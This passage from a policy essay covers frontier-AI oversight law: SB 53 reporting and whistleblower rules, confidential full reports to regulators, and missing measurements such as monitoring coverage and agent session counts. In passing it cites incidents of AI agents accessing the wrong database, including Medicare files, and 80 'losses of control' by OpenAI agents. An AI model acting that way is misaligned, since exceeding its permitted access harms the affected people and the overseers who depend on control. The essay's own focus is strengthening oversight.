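The reports would also have gone to the wrong place. Reports under California's law go to the state's own emergency office, which has no clear duty to warn a ministry in Canberra. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The simplest remedy is to require the developer to tell the affected organisation directly, at the same time as the regulator.

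### Protection for employees

An employee who knew about the Medicare files in August could have reported them before the company did. The law might have protected that person, depending on their job and whom they told.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains billing software and sees an AI agent accessing the wrong database might not qualify. Protected reports must also concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to public bodies, so it might still cover the engineer, but few people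 want to work out which statute applies before they report a problem.

SB 53 protects employees' reports only if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't included, so an OpenAI researcher who took a concern straight to one would have to rely on the company's own rules for protection. Those rules are the subject of the dispute over the three dismissals in October.

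People who qualify for the protection can sue. If they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The governor's experts want to extend the law to contractors, who include many data workers, and to former employees, including people who left because of a safety concern. EU law already covers both groups and has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it may be of little practical use to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

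Illinois's whistleblower rules start in January 2027 and include confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A state regulator will probably learn more from these channels if it publishes examples of reportable problems. An employee can tell much more easily whether monitoring was off for a weekend than whether something is a "catastrophic risk".

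### Full reports in confidence

Developers who don't want to publish sensitive details could give the full report to a regulator and publish a redacted version. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a required document must keep the removed information for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. But it doesn't have to send the full version to the state.

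SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. Its summary, published by the California Legislature, shows that the attorney general could have obtained an unredacted audit report on request, while public-records law would have kept it confidential. A regulator could build on that model:

1. The developer submits the full report and the public version on the same day, with every cut marked and explained.
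2. Officials compare the two. They read the most sensitive material, such as training methods, on the developer's premises so that they don't have to store a copy.
3. The regulator states publicly whether the short version is a fair summary and which conclusions depend on hidden evidence.
4. An independent person settles disputes over redactions, and each redaction lapses after a fixed period unless the developer justifies it again.

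This would have immediately exposed the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report. Instead, readers waited until METR published its review in November. A regulator also wouldn't need Anthropic's permission to come back.

A regulator would still see only what the company had written down, so the right to a full report must include the data behind it, such as the raw answers to a staff survey. The regulator would also need people who can spot a missing benchmark or an implausible compute figure. Spies would target its files, so detailed attack methods should stay with the developer, as should model weights.

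Companies might also become less candid. Lawyers who know that a regulator will read a report may delete admissions like the one in Anthropic's private version. A law could discourage this by punishing misleading omissions but not honest estimates that turn out to be wrong. Even then, a company could move its frank discussions out of the report, so regulators would need to interview the people who wrote it.

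### Evidence first or rules first

SB 53 grew out of advice Newsom requested after his 2024 veto. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out the "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" behind it. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose using the first laws to produce the evidence for later ones.

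AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The short life of recent benchmarks supports this. For example, a law written around SWE-bench Verified would already be out of date.

Developers control most of the evidence that current laws produce. They write the frameworks, summarise their own assessments and decide when they have discovered an incident. If they report that risk is low, the state will have little evidence for stricter rules, even if the risk is higher. Without the power to collect evidence itself, a regulator will probably still lack better evidence when the next generation of models arrives.

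The solution is to separate rules about evidence from rules about acceptable risk. Nobody yet knows what log-perplexity or rate of acceleration should trigger a pause, so a fixed limit could easily be wrong. But regulators already know that they will need dated test results, logs and compute records. Requiring companies to keep these would take up some storage space, and the state could repeal the requirement if it proved useless. If the state waits two years to impose it, records from that period may be permanently lost.

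OpenAI's figures suggest that officials could manage broader reporting, although it would give them more work and many trivial reports could hide the important ones. Even if all 80 losses of control happened within six months, that would be about three reports a week from one company. A regulator could ask for a short notice of each and a full investigation of the worst.

### Measurements no law yet requires

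The European Commission could request some of the missing measurements during an investigation, but none of the laws described here requires developers to report them regularly:

- Dated scores for every major model, including unreleased ones, on the same tests. Log-perplexity on a secret shared text would be a cheap addition.
- Compute divided between experiments, final training runs, safety research and customers. California's experts recommend that developers disclose the compute they use to automate AI development, which would supply one important part.
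- The share of research that AI does, under a definition that stays the same from year to year, with a sample of the work records so that someone else can rate them.
- The date on which staff first used each model, the permissions it had, and the share of its sessions that monitors covered.
- The effort behind negative findings, such as the hours testers spent looking for a jailbreak, the number of separate tasks and every abandoned run.
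- The number of agent sessions in which an incident could have happened. Eighty losses of control in 100,000 sessions would be one in 1,250, while 80 in 10 million would be one in 125,000. California has the 80, but without the number of sessions it can't tell whether OpenAI's agents are becoming safer or OpenAI is simply running fewer of them.
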